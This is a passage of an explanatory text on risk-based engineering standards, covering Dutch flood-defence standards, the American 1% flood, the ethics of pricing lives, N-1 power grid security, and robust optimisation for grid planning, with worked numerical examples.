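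Eijgenraam showed that the quantity to control is the expected yearly loss, which is the probability of a flood multiplied by the damage it would do. Under certain conditions, the cheapest policy keeps this loss within a fixed band. When the loss reaches the top of the band, the authorities raise the dike enough to bring it back to the bottom. As wealth grows, the probability of flooding has to fall from one cycle to the next to keep the loss in the same band.

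In the illustration above, growth of 2% a year doubles the damage in 35 years, so the dike needs to be 21 cm higher by then even if the sea level doesn't change. A relative sea level rise of 6 mm a year would also increase the probability of flooding by 2% a year. Together, these would increase the expected loss by about 4% a year, and the dike would have to be raised by an average of 12 mm a year to offset them.

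Nobody raises a dike by 12 mm. Each project has fixed costs, so it pays to wait and then build a larger step, and a graph of the flood probability over time looks like the teeth of a saw. TU Delft gives typical intervals of almost 100 years for a storm surge barrier and around 50 years for an ordinary dike. Adding sand to a beach has low fixed costs and makes sense more often. (Adaptive plans such as Thames Estuary 2100 also spread protection over several steps.)

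Van Dantzig did not need to work out when to build, because in 1953 the dikes obviously needed raising at once. The usual test for a public investment, that its benefits exceed its costs over its lifetime, doesn't determine the timing. In a growing economy, a higher dike may pass that test decades before it is needed. Eijgenraam's test is based on the first year. Postponing the work saves a year's return on the money but leaves the polder with a higher expected loss for that year. It is time to build once the work would reduce that year's expected loss by at least as much as the return.

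This correction had practical consequences because the standards had hardly changed. According to the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, the value behind the dikes had grown sixfold in the 40 years to 2004. By van Dantzig's formula, that growth alone would justify raising the dikes in Central Holland by about 59 cm. In 2008 a second Delta Committee recommended making every standard ten times as strict. A research team that included Eijgenraam then calculated the economic optimum for all 53 large dike rings and found that only three regions needed stricter standards: parts of the Rhine and Meuse, the south of Flevoland, and some areas near Rotterdam. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* puts the cost of this option at €3.7 billion, compared with €11.5 billion for the committee's tenfold increase. The government accepted the result in 2012,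 and the chairman of the second committee later agreed.

The team also found that the economically best standards were often strictest along the rivers. Damage depends on the depth of the water, and polders along the rivers can fill deeper than polders by the sea. The legal standards were strictest on the coast, where the land is lowest, because protection was assumed to be most valuable there.

These optima are imprecise. A calculated standard of 1 in 2,000 had an 80% confidence interval from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,000, mostly because the damage in 2050 is hard to estimate. On a coast like Central Holland's, that factor of five corresponds to about half a metre of dike height. The ranking of the areas was more stable than the individual numbers, and the decision to strengthen only three regions depended mainly on that ranking.

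### From water levels to failure probabilities

The first committee's assumption about spare strength proved wrong for river dikes. In the early 2000s the government began a national risk analysis that looked at all the ways a dike can fail. Water can seep underneath and carry away sand until the dike collapses, a process called piping. A soaked slope can also slide while the water is still well below the crest. The analysis found that river dikes built for a 1 in 1,250 water level often had a yearly failure probability of around 1 in 100. For most dike rings, the chance of failure was higher than the chance of exceeding the design level, whereas the committee had expected it to be lower.

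Since 2017, Dutch law has set a maximum probability of flooding instead of a water level that defences must withstand. The authorities divided the main defences into 234 segments, averaging 15 km in length, each with its own limit of between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000,000 a year. Each limit applies to the whole segment because a longer dike has more places to fail. For example, if a segment consists of 50 stretches that fail independently, each with a probability of 1 in 50,000 a year, the chance that at least one fails is about 1 in 1,000 a year.

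Every segment must first meet a limit on individual risk. The yearly probability that a person at any protected location dies in a flood must not exceed 1 in 100,000. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection gives the calculation:

individual risk = probability of flooding × mortality × (1 − fraction evacuated)

Mortality, the share of people present during a flood who die, is typically about 1% but can reach 10% in small, deep polders that fill quickly. If mortality is 1% and half the residents leave in time, the highest allowed flood probability is 1 in 500. For a deep polder with 10% mortality and no evacuation, the limit is 1 in 10,000.

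Economists then calculated the flood probability that would minimise the sum of dike costs and expected damage, using a value of €6.7 million per death, a discount rate of 5.5% and projected conditions in 2050. Where this probability was lower than the individual risk limit required, it became the basis for the standard. Individual risk was the basis in about a third of the segments, and the economic calculation was the basis in most of the others.

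The third consideration was group risk, the chance that one flood kills many people. It led to stricter standards for six segments in the south-west, around Rotterdam and Dordrecht. If all Dutch defences meet the standards, the yearly probability of a flood that kills at least 10,000 people will be about 1 in 100,000.

The sea dikes of South Holland previously had to withstand a 1 in 10,000 water level. The new limits for the same area range from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 30,000, but they cover every type of failure along a whole segment, so the old and new figures are not directly comparable. The Expertise Network judges that the new requirements are stricter in practice for almost all segments, even though some of the figures look weaker.

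Each segment also has a stricter alert value. Once its flood probability exceeds that value, the managers tell the minister. They can then start planning reinforcements, which may take many years, before the segment reaches its legal limit.

Many dikes do not yet meet the legal standard. In 2004 only about half of the main defences were known to meet the old standard. The deadline for meeting the current one is 2050, and by January 2026 the authorities had strengthened 230 of the 1,400 km that need work, according to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Hoogwaterbeschermingsprogramma* (2026), a letter from the infrastructure minister to parliament.

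### Revising the standards

The law requires a review every 12 years. The first review found no reason to change most standards but identified 36 segments where a change was worth considering. In a letter of January 2026, the minister announced plans to relax the standards for several of these segments. On the Wadden Sea island of Schiermonnikoog, the maximum flood probability would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and for one segment on Terschelling it would rise from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 100. For two segments on the river Waal, it would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 3,000.

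The main reasons were better simulations of how floods spread and more optimistic estimates of how many people could reach safety. Officials in the north wanted a separate approach for the islands, but the minister refused for the sake of national consistency. The government told the Dutch lower house that the individual limit of 1 in 100,000 would remain (Tweede Kamer, 2026). That is correct, but it depends heavily on evacuation. With a flood probability of 1 in 100, the limit holds only if a flood kills no more than 1 in 1,000 residents. If the evacuation estimate is too optimistic, islanders would have less protection than the law requires.

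The Expertise Network, known by its Dutch initials ENW, has advised engineers to account for climate change by designing for the average expected pace of change in water levels, not a high one. ENW's *Advies aan DGWB inzake omgaan met klimaatverandering* bases this on the same cost-benefit principles as the standards. The advice is easier to defend for an ordinary dike, which engineers can raise again if the sea rises faster than expected, than for a structure that is expensive to modify.

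A standard that sets only a probability of failure can also discourage sensible designs, because it gives designers no credit for reducing the damage a failure causes. *Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences* (den Heijer, van Gelder and Kok, 2025) gives the example of a dike with a clay core, which breaches more slowly than a sand dike and leaves a smaller gap, so less water gets in.

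Their remedy is an adapted version of van Dantzig's formula that designers can use without the heavy computation behind the 2017 standards. For a reinforcement t years from now, the best probability is approximately

P = (I r B / D) × f / (1 + g)^t

where D is the damage today, g is the rate of economic growth, and f corrects for waves washing over the dike and for the rising cost of higher dikes. In the illustration above, with f equal to 1 and growth of 2%, a 30-year delay would change the best probability from 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 20,000. If a clay core halved the damage, the formula would allow twice the failure probability. Den Heijer and colleagues compared their results with the economic inputs to the 2017 standards for 73 segments and found good agreement. This shows that the short formula reproduces the longer calculation, but it does not test the assumptions that the two share.

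### The American 1% flood

The American 100-year flood standard, often contrasted with the Netherlands' 10,000-year one, began as an insurance rule. The National Flood Insurance Program, which Congress created in 1968, uses the 100-year flood, which has a 1% chance of happening in any year, to mark the zone where owners with federally backed mortgages must buy flood insurance. Officials settled on 1% as a compromise between restricting construction and keeping floodplains usable, without calculating the best level of protection for each town.

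A house just outside the zone can face almost the same risk as its neighbour just inside, yet people read the boundary as a line between danger and safety. Levees strengthen this false impression. If a levee meets the programme's requirements for the 1% flood, owners behind it may no longer have to buy insurance, although a larger flood can still reach them.

Van Dantzig's formula, with the invented costs used above, gives a rough estimate that a 1% standard would be the best economic choice if a flood did about €180 million of damage. A flood might do that much damage in a small town, but it would do far more in a city. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* cites a 2006 recommendation by Galloway and colleagues that densely populated or vulnerable American areas should have protection against a 500-year flood.

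New Orleans is such an area. Before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the Army Corps of Engineers had designed its defences for a "standard project hurricane", a hypothetical storm with the most severe conditions considered reasonably characteristic of the region. This standard resembled the Delta Committee's most adverse surge. Several flood walls along the city's canals gave way during Katrina before the water reached their tops, so the choice of storm was only part of the problem. Engineers had also overestimated the strength of the defences, as on the Dutch rivers.

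The federal government then spent around $14 billion on stronger levees, flood walls, pumps and surge barriers. Congress set the target at the 1% level, which the city needed to stay eligible for the insurance programme. The Corps also checked the structures against a 500-year surge, so that they would be more likely to survive water coming over the top. The system held during Hurricane Ida in 2021, but in any year a surge beyond the 1% level is 100 times as likely as one beyond a 1 in 10,000 level.

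Part of this difference is defensible. Hurricane surges tend to have a heavier tail than North Sea storms, so making a flood ten times rarer means raising the defences further, at greater cost. This is a reason to calculate the optimum for New Orleans, but the 1% level did not come from such a calculation.

### The objection to pricing lives and catastrophes

A value of €6.7 million per death reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay €67 to reduce their yearly chance of death by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay €6.7 million to prevent one expected death. A Dutch survey found a value of about €6 million for a flood death and €2.5 million for a road death. People seem to demand more protection from dangers they cannot control. That is reasonable, but it means the value placed on preventing a death depends on the cause.

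Some critics object to using such prices at all. They argue that a government owes each resident safety from flooding, regardless of how much property stands nearby. A purely economic standard would protect a polder full of expensive offices better than an equally populated polder of cheap houses, even if every life had the same price. In the Dutch debate, some argued that standards should rest mainly on the risk of death, and the second Delta Committee warned against relying heavily on technical calculations. The limit on individual risk meets part of this objection, because it applies to every resident, however little a flood there would cost.

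Discounting also makes future deaths count for less. At 5.5% a year, a death 50 years from now is valued at about €460,000 today, unless the analysis also raises the value of a life as incomes grow. It makes sense to discount money, which can earn a return in the meantime, but it is much less clear why a death in 2075 should matter less than a death this year.

The method is weakest in how it treats catastrophes. A flood that would kill 10,000 people and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year causes an average of 0.1 deaths a year, which is counted as a cost of €670,000 a year. Unrelated accidents that kill one person every ten years are counted as the same cost. But losing a whole town at once also destroys families, institutions and the means of recovery, and these losses are left out when deaths are valued separately and added up.

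Van Dantzig's imaginary insurance fund has a similar problem, because it could not pay for an actual flood. In the illustration, the best dike leaves an expected loss of €1.8 million a year. A fund of €60 million can cover that on average, but a single flood would cost €20 billion. An insurer covering hundreds of polders with unrelated flood risks could pool them, but a country whose economy depends on a few polders cannot. Some analysts square the damage to give large losses extra weight. The 2017 standards deal with mass casualties separately through group risk, which changed the standards for only six segments.

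Planners who refuse to put a price on preventing deaths still have to make the choice, because any dike leaves some deaths that a higher one would have prevented. The minister's 2026 letter makes a related argument that money spent on needlessly strict standards in one place cannot go to urgent work elsewhere. A stated price at least lets people see this trade-off and dispute it.

For dikes, the dispute also changes the design less than one might expect. When van Dantzig doubled the damage to account for "ideal values", the dike he calculated rose by about 27 cm. Someone who thinks the official figures understate the full harm of a flood by a factor of ten should want a dike about 76 cm higher in Central Holland. A modest increase in height can therefore settle the moral disagreement, provided the tide records accurately show how quickly high water becomes rare.

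## How power grids are run to survive the loss of any one component

The amount of power that a grid can safely carry changes with demand, the weather and the equipment in service, whereas a dike keeps the same height for decades. Grid operators therefore check their safety margin throughout the day. Their main rule, the N-1 criterion, is that if a grid with N components in service suddenly loses any one of them, the rest must stay within their limits. Engineers call such a loss a contingency, and it is the grid's counterpart to the design flood.

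Grid operators plan for the loss of any one component because a single failure can cascade. When a line fails, its power shifts almost instantly to other lines. If this overloads one of them, protective equipment disconnects it to prevent damage, which pushes more power onto the rest. A fault on one line can black out a whole region in this way.

### The check in the control room

EU operators apply the criterion under *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485*. Each operator lists the contingencies it considers credible. At least every 15 minutes, a computer takes the latest state of the grid, removes the first item on the list from a model, calculates where the power would flow instead, and compares the flows and voltages with their limits. It then restores that item and repeats the calculation for the next.

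A calculation can show acceptable flows and voltages after a fault even though the grid would never settle into that state. Generators across a grid turn in step, and a short circuit can throw one of them out of step within seconds. Simulating this takes much longer than calculating flows and voltages, so European operators assess stability in offline studies, at least once a year, to find the limits they must stay within.

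If any case fails, the operator tries to fix the problem before the contingency happens. Switching lines or adjusting transformers can reroute some of the power. The operator can also redispatch, which means ordering one power station to generate less and another to generate more. The computer then runs the list again, and the operator keeps adjusting until every case passes. Until then, the grid is in what the regulation calls an "alert state", although no customers have lost power.

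### The price of the rule

Suppose three identical parallel lines, each able to carry 1,000 MW, connect a city to distant power stations. (These numbers are invented.) Together they could carry 3,000 MW, but if one failed at that load, the other two would have to carry 1,500 MW each. The N-1 limit is therefore 2,000 MW, the most that two lines can carry. In normal operation each line carries no more than 667 MW, so at least a third of the capacity is unused.

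The limit is lower if the lines differ in impedance, which is roughly their opposition to the current. Among parallel lines, the one with the lowest impedance carries the most power. If line A has half the impedance of each of lines B and C, it carries as much as the other two together.

| Line out of service | Share on the most heavily loaded line | Most the lines can carry together |
|---|---|---|
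| None | 1/2 | 2,000 MW |
| A | 1/2 | 2,000 MW |
| B or C | 2/3 | 1,500 MW |

The worst case sets the limit, so these lines may carry only 1,500 MW, half of their combined rating. Here, losing the line that carries the most power would limit the total less than losing one of the others. This is one reason operators simulate every case instead of guessing which is worst.

Leaving capacity unused costs money when the city needs more power than the limit allows. With identical lines and a demand of 2,300 MW, a local power station must supply the 300 MW above the limit. If distant power costs €40 per megawatt-hour and local power costs €100, the rule costs €18,000 an hour.

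Operators can use some of the idle capacity by acting after a failure instead of before it. A line heats up slowly, so it can carry more than its normal rating for a short time. Suppose each of the three identical lines can carry 1,200 MW for 15 minutes, and a local power station can replace the excess within that time. The three lines can then carry 2,400 MW together, because the remaining two can carry it briefly if one fails. The European regulation allows this if the operator has prepared the response and can complete it in time, but the grid then depends on the response as well as the lines.

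### Reserves for the largest loss

Losing a large power station leaves the whole grid short of power. The remaining generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current falls, so operators keep reserve capacity to replace the lost output. In Great Britain, Ireland and the Nordic countries, European regulation requires the fastest reserves to match the largest imbalance that a single failure could cause. Operators of the much larger continental grid hold enough fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 MW. When the frequency there falls far enough, half of this reserve must respond within 15 seconds and all of it within 30. Slower reserves then bring the frequency back to normal.

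One large unit can therefore raise costs for everyone. If the largest possible loss on an island is 500 MW and a developer connects a 1,000 MW power cable from the mainland, the operator needs twice as much fast reserve whenever the cable is fully loaded.

The United States has a similar rule. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the grid. Its *Disturbance Control Standard* requires each organisation that balances supply and demand to plan for reserves at least as large as its most severe single contingency. After a loss, these organisations have 15 minutes to restore the balance and must then rebuild their reserves. An earlier version, *Standard BAL-002-1*, set a default of 90 minutes for rebuilding them.

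Operators do not have to recover within 15 minutes if several losses together exceed the most severe single contingency. NERC's *Disturbance Control Performance* (2015) explains that forcing operators to use all their reserves could have serious unintended consequences, and it leaves larger losses to other standards. FERC, the federal energy regulator, told NERC to study the risks of those larger losses.

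A sudden loss of demand also upsets the balance and pushes the frequency up. Data centres reduced their demand by more than 1,000 MW in each of two events in 2025, according to the American Public Power Association's (2026) account of NERC's yearly assessment. NERC now proposes to register such large consumers and write mandatory standards for them.

### A second failure, and the American categories

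After one failure, the remaining grid must be made ready for another. If one of the three identical lines fails while they are carrying 2,000 MW, the other two will be full, and losing either would overload the last. The N-1 limit for two lines is 1,000 MW, so the operator must quickly find another 1,000 MW near the city. The European regulation applies the same rule to the weakened grid, but allows the operator the time needed to readjust before requiring compliance.

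In the sequence engineers call N-1-1, one component fails, operators have time to readjust the grid, and then a second component fails. This is less demanding than N-2, in which both components fail before anyone can respond.

NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* (TPL-001) requires planners to test, years ahead, how the grid would handle sequences of component failures. In only some of the standard's main categories may the plan rely on disconnecting customers whose own supply has not failed.

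| Category | What fails | Disconnecting other customers |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Nothing | No |
| P1 | One generator, line, transformer or similar component | No, with small exceptions |
| P2 | One line section, or equipment inside a substation | Depends on the fault and the voltage |
| P3 | A generator, then another component after readjustment | No, with small exceptions |
| P4 | One component, and a circuit breaker sticks | Generally not above 300 kV |
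| P5 | One component, and a protection device without a backup fails | Not above 300 kV |
| P6 | Two transmission components, with readjustment in between | Yes |
| P7 | Two circuits on the same towers, or both poles of a direct-current line | Yes |

In every category, the grid must remain stable without cascading failures. If a simulation shows the grid failing this test, the planner must adopt a corrective plan, which might include a new line or an automatic scheme that disconnects generators. Small exceptions allow planners in the United States to disconnect up to 75 MW of customer demand, but they must consult the public before relying on this in the first few years of a plan. The categories are more lenient about combinations of failures than about most single failures, so the standard already takes some rough account of likelihood.

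The standard also lists extreme events beyond these categories, which planners must study but the grid need not withstand. They include the loss of a second component before operators can readjust the grid, the loss of a whole substation, a wildfire, a cyber attack, and a gas pipeline failure that stops two power stations. If the study shows that an event would cause a cascade of failures, the planner must evaluate ways to make it less likely or less harmful, but the standard does not require the planner to carry them out.

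That gap is large on paper, but closing it completely would be impossibly expensive, since no grid can keep supplying a city after losing every line into it. The study does give planners a chance to find cheap improvements. A separate standard, TPL-008, covers extreme heat and cold. A revised TPL-001 that deals with solar, wind and battery plants reached its final ballot in July 2026 (Coyne, 2026, *Standards Update*).

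### Whether there are enough power stations

The N-1 check starts from the equipment available now. Planners separately assess supply adequacy, which is whether enough power stations will be available in the future, such as on a cold evening five years from now. They usually do this with probabilities. The loss-of-load expectation is the average number of days a year on which the available supply would fall short of demand. A common North American target is one day in ten years, or 0.1 days a year.

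A hypothetical grid has ten power stations of 100 MW each. Each is out of order 8% of the time, independently of the others. Demand peaks at 700 MW on 17 cold days a year and is too low to matter on other days. A shortage occurs on a cold day if at least four stations are out, which has a probability of 0.58%. The loss-of-load expectation is 17 × 0.0058, or 0.1 days a year, so the grid just meets the target.

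A small change in the inputs can change the result a lot. The American Public Power Association reports that conventional power stations in North America had a forced outage rate of 9.2% in 2025, compared with 7 to 8% historically. Raising the outage rate in the example from 8% to 9.2% increases the expectation to 0.16 days a year, or about one day in six years.

The N-1 test would not reveal this problem. With all ten stations running, the grid can lose one and still have 900 MW for a demand of 700 MW. The test does not measure how often too many stations will be out at once for redispatch to help.

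The loss-of-load expectation has the opposite weakness, because in its simplest form it adds up the output of power stations as if the lines could deliver it anywhere. A grid can have plenty of spare generation and still collapse in seconds, as the grids of Spain and Portugal did in April 2025. The measure also counts a day with a 10 MW shortage the same as a day with a 300 MW shortage. The calculation above assumes that breakdowns are unrelated. If each cold day also brought a 1% chance that frozen gas supplies would stop four stations together, the expectation would rise from 0.1 to about 0.27 days a year.

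### The case for using probabilities

The main objection to N-1 is that it ignores how likely each contingency is. A line that fails every year counts the same as one that fails every 50 years once both are on the list of contingencies, and most combinations of failures are not on the list.

Suppose the operator in the city with three identical lines ignores the N-1 limit and sends all 2,300 MW over them. If one line fails, the other two overload and trip, and the whole city loses power for three hours. At €10,000 for each megawatt-hour that customers do not receive, the blackout costs €69 million. The expected cost of such a blackout depends on the weather, but obeying N-1 costs €18,000 an hour in all conditions.

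| Weather | Chance that a given line fails in an hour | Expected blackout cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 in 100,000 | €2,100 |
| Average | 1 in 10,000 | €20,700 |
| Storm | 1 in 1,000 | €207,000 |

N-1 is roughly right in average weather, but on a calm day it costs almost nine times as much as the damage it prevents. In a storm it may be too weak. Reducing the flow to 1,000 MW would keep the city supplied even if two lines failed, at an extra cost of €60,000 an hour. That would be worthwhile if about three in ten line failures in the storm caused a second line to fail.

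Engineers have proposed probabilistic alternatives since the 1970s. Karangelos, Panciatici and Wehenkel (2016), in *Whither probabilistic security management for real-time operation of power systems?*, suggest that an operator should choose the actions u that

minimise C₀(u) + Σ π_c C_c(u) + E[s(u)], subject to P(s(u) ≤ s_max) ≥ 1 − ε

Here C₀ is the cost of precautions, π_c is the probability of contingency c, C_c is the cost of responding to it, and s is the harm to customers from lost power. The first part minimises the expected total cost. The constraint limits the probability of a very severe interruption, with s above s_max, to at most a small number ε. The calculation also includes the chance that the operator's response will fail, which the ordinary N-1 check leaves out.

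Suppose the city's lines can carry 2,300 MW for a few minutes after a failure while a fast local power station starts, and that this response works 99% of the time. In average weather, the expected cost of a blackout falls to about €200 an hour, so on cost alone the operator should rely on the response and save the €18,000. But the chance of a blackout would be 3 in a million each hour, or about once in 38 years. If ε is one in a million, the operator must return to the N-1 limit except on calm days. Like the Dutch limit on group risk, the constraint prevents the operator from accepting too high a chance of catastrophe just because the average cost is low.

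Operators have been slow to adopt probabilistic criteria. *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (2019) reports that operators find these criteria complex and are satisfied with the results they get from existing ones. Karangelos and colleagues list practical obstacles: poor data, heavy computation, disputes over who should pay for security and who should bear the interruptions, and the difficulty of proving that society would gain from the change.

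Simulating the loss of every pair of components takes far more computing than simulating every single loss. A grid with 5,000 components has 5,000 possible single losses but about 12.5 million possible pairs. At a tenth of a second per simulation, one processor would need about eight minutes for the single losses and two weeks for the pairs. More processors would shorten that time, but there would still be no reliable failure rates for events that have hardly ever happened.

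A simple rule is also easier to enforce. American planners must keep the evidence for their studies for three years, and an auditor can check whether they tested the required categories and whether each case passed. With a probabilistic limit, the auditor would have to argue about every failure rate behind it, and an operator under pressure to cut costs would have a reason to choose optimistic rates.

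This is a good argument for keeping a pass-or-fail test in the control room, but the list of contingencies can still change with the weather. Under the European regulation, operators must add combined failures with a common cause to the list when the weather makes them significantly more likely. An operator can do this without knowing whether a storm multiplies the risk by 50 or by 200. *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (2025) reports that European operators must also develop a probabilistic approach by 2027, and that current assessments still rely largely on N-1.

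## Robust optimisation of power systems

An N-1 check works through a list of contingencies. This is practical for lines and generators, but no operator could list every way in which the output of a hundred wind farms might differ from the forecast. Robust optimisation starts from an uncertainty set, the range of conditions over which a plan must work, and finds the cheapest plan that satisfies its constraints for every condition in the set:

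minimise c(x) subject to g(x, u) ≤ 0 for every u in U

Here x is the decision, such as how much reserve to buy, and c(x) is its cost. The conditions u can lie anywhere in the uncertainty set U. The constraint g(x, u) ≤ 0 might require the reserve to cover any shortfall. The search for damaging weather on La Palma, described earlier, solved a problem of this type. Planners don't need probabilities to solve such problems, but they do have to choose U, and that choice largely determines the plan's cost.

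### From the full worst case to a budget

A hypothetical grid has 100 wind farms, each of which can produce up to 5 MW less than forecast. The operator must hold enough reserve to cover the total shortfall.

The simplest version of the method, which Allen Soyster published in 1973, assumes that every uncertain quantity takes its worst value at once. The operator then needs 500 MW of reserve. This is enough as long as no farm falls more than 5 MW short, but it is expensive, and the coincidence it protects against may be very unlikely.

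Around 2000, Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski proposed sets shaped like ellipsoids, which exclude the extreme corners. If farm j falls 5u_j MW short, with u_j between −1 and 1, the set contains only conditions in which the sum of the u_j² is at most Ω², where the planner chooses Ω. With Ω = 3, the worst case is that every farm falls 1.5 MW short, so the operator needs 150 MW. The squared terms make the problem harder to solve, especially when the plan includes on-off decisions such as whether to start a power station.

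In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim avoided the squared terms by introducing a budget of uncertainty, G, which lets at most G of the n uncertain quantities take their worst values. With a budget of 30, the worst case is 30 farms each falling 5 MW short, which again requires 150 MW.

There are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to choose 30 farms out of 100, but the planner doesn't have to check them. If farm j can fall d_j short, a reserve R is large enough whenever there are numbers p and q_j, none of them negative, such that

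R ≥ G p + Σ q_j, and p + q_j ≥ d_j for every farm

For the identical farms, setting p = 5 and every q_j = 0 gives R = 150. An ordinary linear programming solver can easily handle these 101 constraints.

Bertsimas and Sim also derived an upper bound on the chance that the reserve is too small. If the errors are independent and symmetric, so that each farm is as likely to exceed its forecast by a given amount as to fall short by it, the chance is at most exp(−G²/2n) for a budget of G and n farms. For a budget of 30 and 100 farms, this is exp(−4.5), or about 1.1%. The true chance can be much lower. If every farm were always exactly 5 MW above or below its forecast, the total shortfall would exceed 150 MW about once in 1,100 times. The operator can therefore do without 70% of the full reserve at very little risk, provided the errors are independent.

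### When the wind drops everywhere

Wind farms are exposed to the same weather, so a front that arrives six hours late leaves them all below forecast at the same time. In the extreme case, all 100 farms have the same error, which might be equally likely to lie anywhere from 5 MW below the forecast to 5 MW above it. Their total output is then equally likely to lie anywhere from 500 MW below the forecast to 500 MW above it.

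| Budget | Reserve | Highest chance of a shortage, independent errors | Chance of a shortage, one shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 MW | 61% | 45% |
| 20 | 100 MW | 14% | 40% |
| 30 | 150 MW | 1.1% | 35% |
| 40 | 200 MW | 0.03% | 30% |
| 100 | 500 MW | 0 | 0 |

With an uncertainty budget of 30, the operator would expect a shortage at most 1.1% of the time, but would get one 35% of the time if the errors are shared. Raising the budget to 40 makes the 1.1% bound about 30 times smaller but hardly reduces shortages caused by shared errors.

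Much weaker links between the farms also increase the required reserve. The planner can represent correlation by stretching the ellipsoid in the direction in which all farms fall short together. If every pair of farms has a correlation of 0.1, the set with Ω = 3 requires a reserve of 3 × 5 × √(100 + 9,900 × 0.1), or 495 MW, which is almost the full worst case.

Researchers have built correlation into uncertainty sets in other ways. *Adaptive Robust Optimization with Dynamic Uncertainty Sets for Multi-Period Economic Dispatch* (2014) uses sets in which the conditions in one period depend on those in earlier periods, and a budget limits the part that earlier periods do not explain. Cayet and Farnoosh (2022), in *A robust structural electric system model with significant share of intermittent renewables*, plan investment for the French region of Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes. They convert demand and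 renewable output into uncorrelated combinations, estimate from past data how far each can move from its present value in the next period, and link the largest moves into extreme sequences. This is more realistic than treating every hour separately, but quantities that are uncorrelated on ordinary days can still reach their extremes together, so planners still need to examine what happens in the worst weather.

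### Deciding now and adjusting later

Large power stations can take hours to start, so operators decide the day before which ones to run, a step called unit commitment. The next day, they can still adjust the output of the stations that are running. A plan that fixed every station's output in advance, for all conditions in the set, would be needlessly expensive or even impossible.

Two-stage robust optimisation, also called adaptive robust optimisation, takes the later adjustment into account:

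minimise over x: c(x) + max over u in U of [min over y of b(y)]

The operator first chooses the commitment x. The conditions u then turn out as badly as the set permits, and the operator chooses the cheapest redispatch y that is possible given x and u. The operator chooses x to minimise the commitment cost plus the worst-case redispatch cost.

For example, a grid has a northern and a southern region, and the wind farms in either region can fall 100 MW short for an hour tomorrow. The budget is one, so only one region falls short. Each region has a 100 MW power station that costs €10,000 to start and €50 per megawatt-hour to run. The line between the regions has 40 MW to spare, and every megawatt-hour that customers do not receive costs €10,000. (These numbers are invented.)

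Planners usually solve such problems by column-and-constraint generation, which Zeng and Zhao published in 2013. In each round, planners add the most damaging condition to a short list and plan again, as in the search on La Palma, but they measure damage by total cost instead of the size of the shortfall.

| Round | Conditions on the list | Cheapest plan | Worst cost on the list | Worst condition in the set | Cost in that condition |
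|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecast | Start neither | €0 | Shortfall in the north | €1,000,000 |
| 2 | Forecast, north | Start northern station | €15,000 | Shortfall in the south | €612,000 |
| 3 | Forecast, north, south | Start both | €25,000 | Either shortfall | €25,000 |

The algorithm finds the cheapest plan for a list of conditions, then adds the condition in which that plan costs the most. Each added condition brings new constraints and its own redispatch variables, the "columns". The plan's highest cost over the listed conditions is a lower bound on the best achievable worst-case cost, because the list may lack a damaging condition. Its cost in the worst of all possible conditions is an upper bound, because a better plan may exist. The algorithm stops when the two bounds are equal, since no other plan can then have a lower worst-case cost.

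If the line could carry 100 MW, the northern station alone would cover both regions at a cost of €15,000. The stronger line would save €10,000 in that hour, even though it would carry no power if the forecast were right.

The hard part is finding the worst condition. As on La Palma, it lies at a corner of the set, but a set with many dimensions has an enormous number of corners. *A Machine Learning Approach to Two-Stage Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) compares solution times for unit commitment and finds that the robust version takes considerably longer than the ordinary one. (Adversarial training of neural networks alternates in a similar way between finding damaging inputs and learning to handle them.)

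Unit commitment was also an early test of the method on a real grid. In 2013, Bertsimas, Litvinov and colleagues applied it to ISO New England's system. Their model selected which stations to start before the conditions were known and set each station's output afterwards, with constraints to keep the grid secure. As Mantegna, Dimanchev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncertainty-Aware Grid Planning in the Real World*, they used a version of the budget that lets many quantities deviate partly instead of a few deviating fully, because this is easier to solve.

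Robust optimisation suits day-ahead planning well because operators see new forecast errors every day and can soon tell whether the uncertainty set is too small. People planning power stations for 2050 don't get that feedback.

### Europe without wind or sun

A grid that runs on wind and sunshine has to get through long spells with little of either, called *Dunkelflaute* in German. *Adaptive Robust Optimization for European Electricity System Planning Considering Regional Dunkelflaute Events* (Bernecker, Sgarciu and colleagues, 2025) designs a carbon-free system for 24 countries in 2050 that can survive such a spell in January. The first stage of the model sets how many wind turbines, solar panels, batteries, hydrogen stores and transmission lines to build. The second stage runs the system through the worst weather in the uncertainty set and can cut some demand at a high price.

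One study divides Europe into six weather regions. In a bad week, a region's wind or solar output falls to the lowest level for that week in 40 years of records. The uncertainty budget is the maximum number of regions that can have a bad week at once. Without any bad weeks, the system costs about €152 billion a year.

| Regions in the budget | Increase in total cost | Added by the last region |
|---|---|---|
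| 1 | 9% | 9 points |
| 2 | 31% | 22 points |
| 3 | 51% | 20 points |
| 4 | 62% | 11 points |
| 5 | 69% | 7 points |
| 6 | 71% | 2 points |

A region short of power can import it from its neighbours. When the neighbours are short too, imports and batteries are no longer enough, and the model adds hydrogen stores that are filled in windier weeks. Once most of these stores are built, extending the shortage to another region makes little difference. The separate budgets for wind and sun also partly explain why the curve flattens. A budget of four can take the wind from four regions and the sun from a different set of four. In the worst case found at that budget, all six regions lost wind, sun or both.

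These percentages probably overstate the cost of robustness. The comparison case uses weather averaged over 40 years, which smooths out the ordinary calm spells that any sensible plan would cover. The model does not allow extra nuclear plants or hydrogen transfers between regions. A bad spell across all six regions may also combine the worst weeks of different years, which never happened together. However, the model uses four-hour averages and excludes bad weather outside January, so some needs could be missing from the results.

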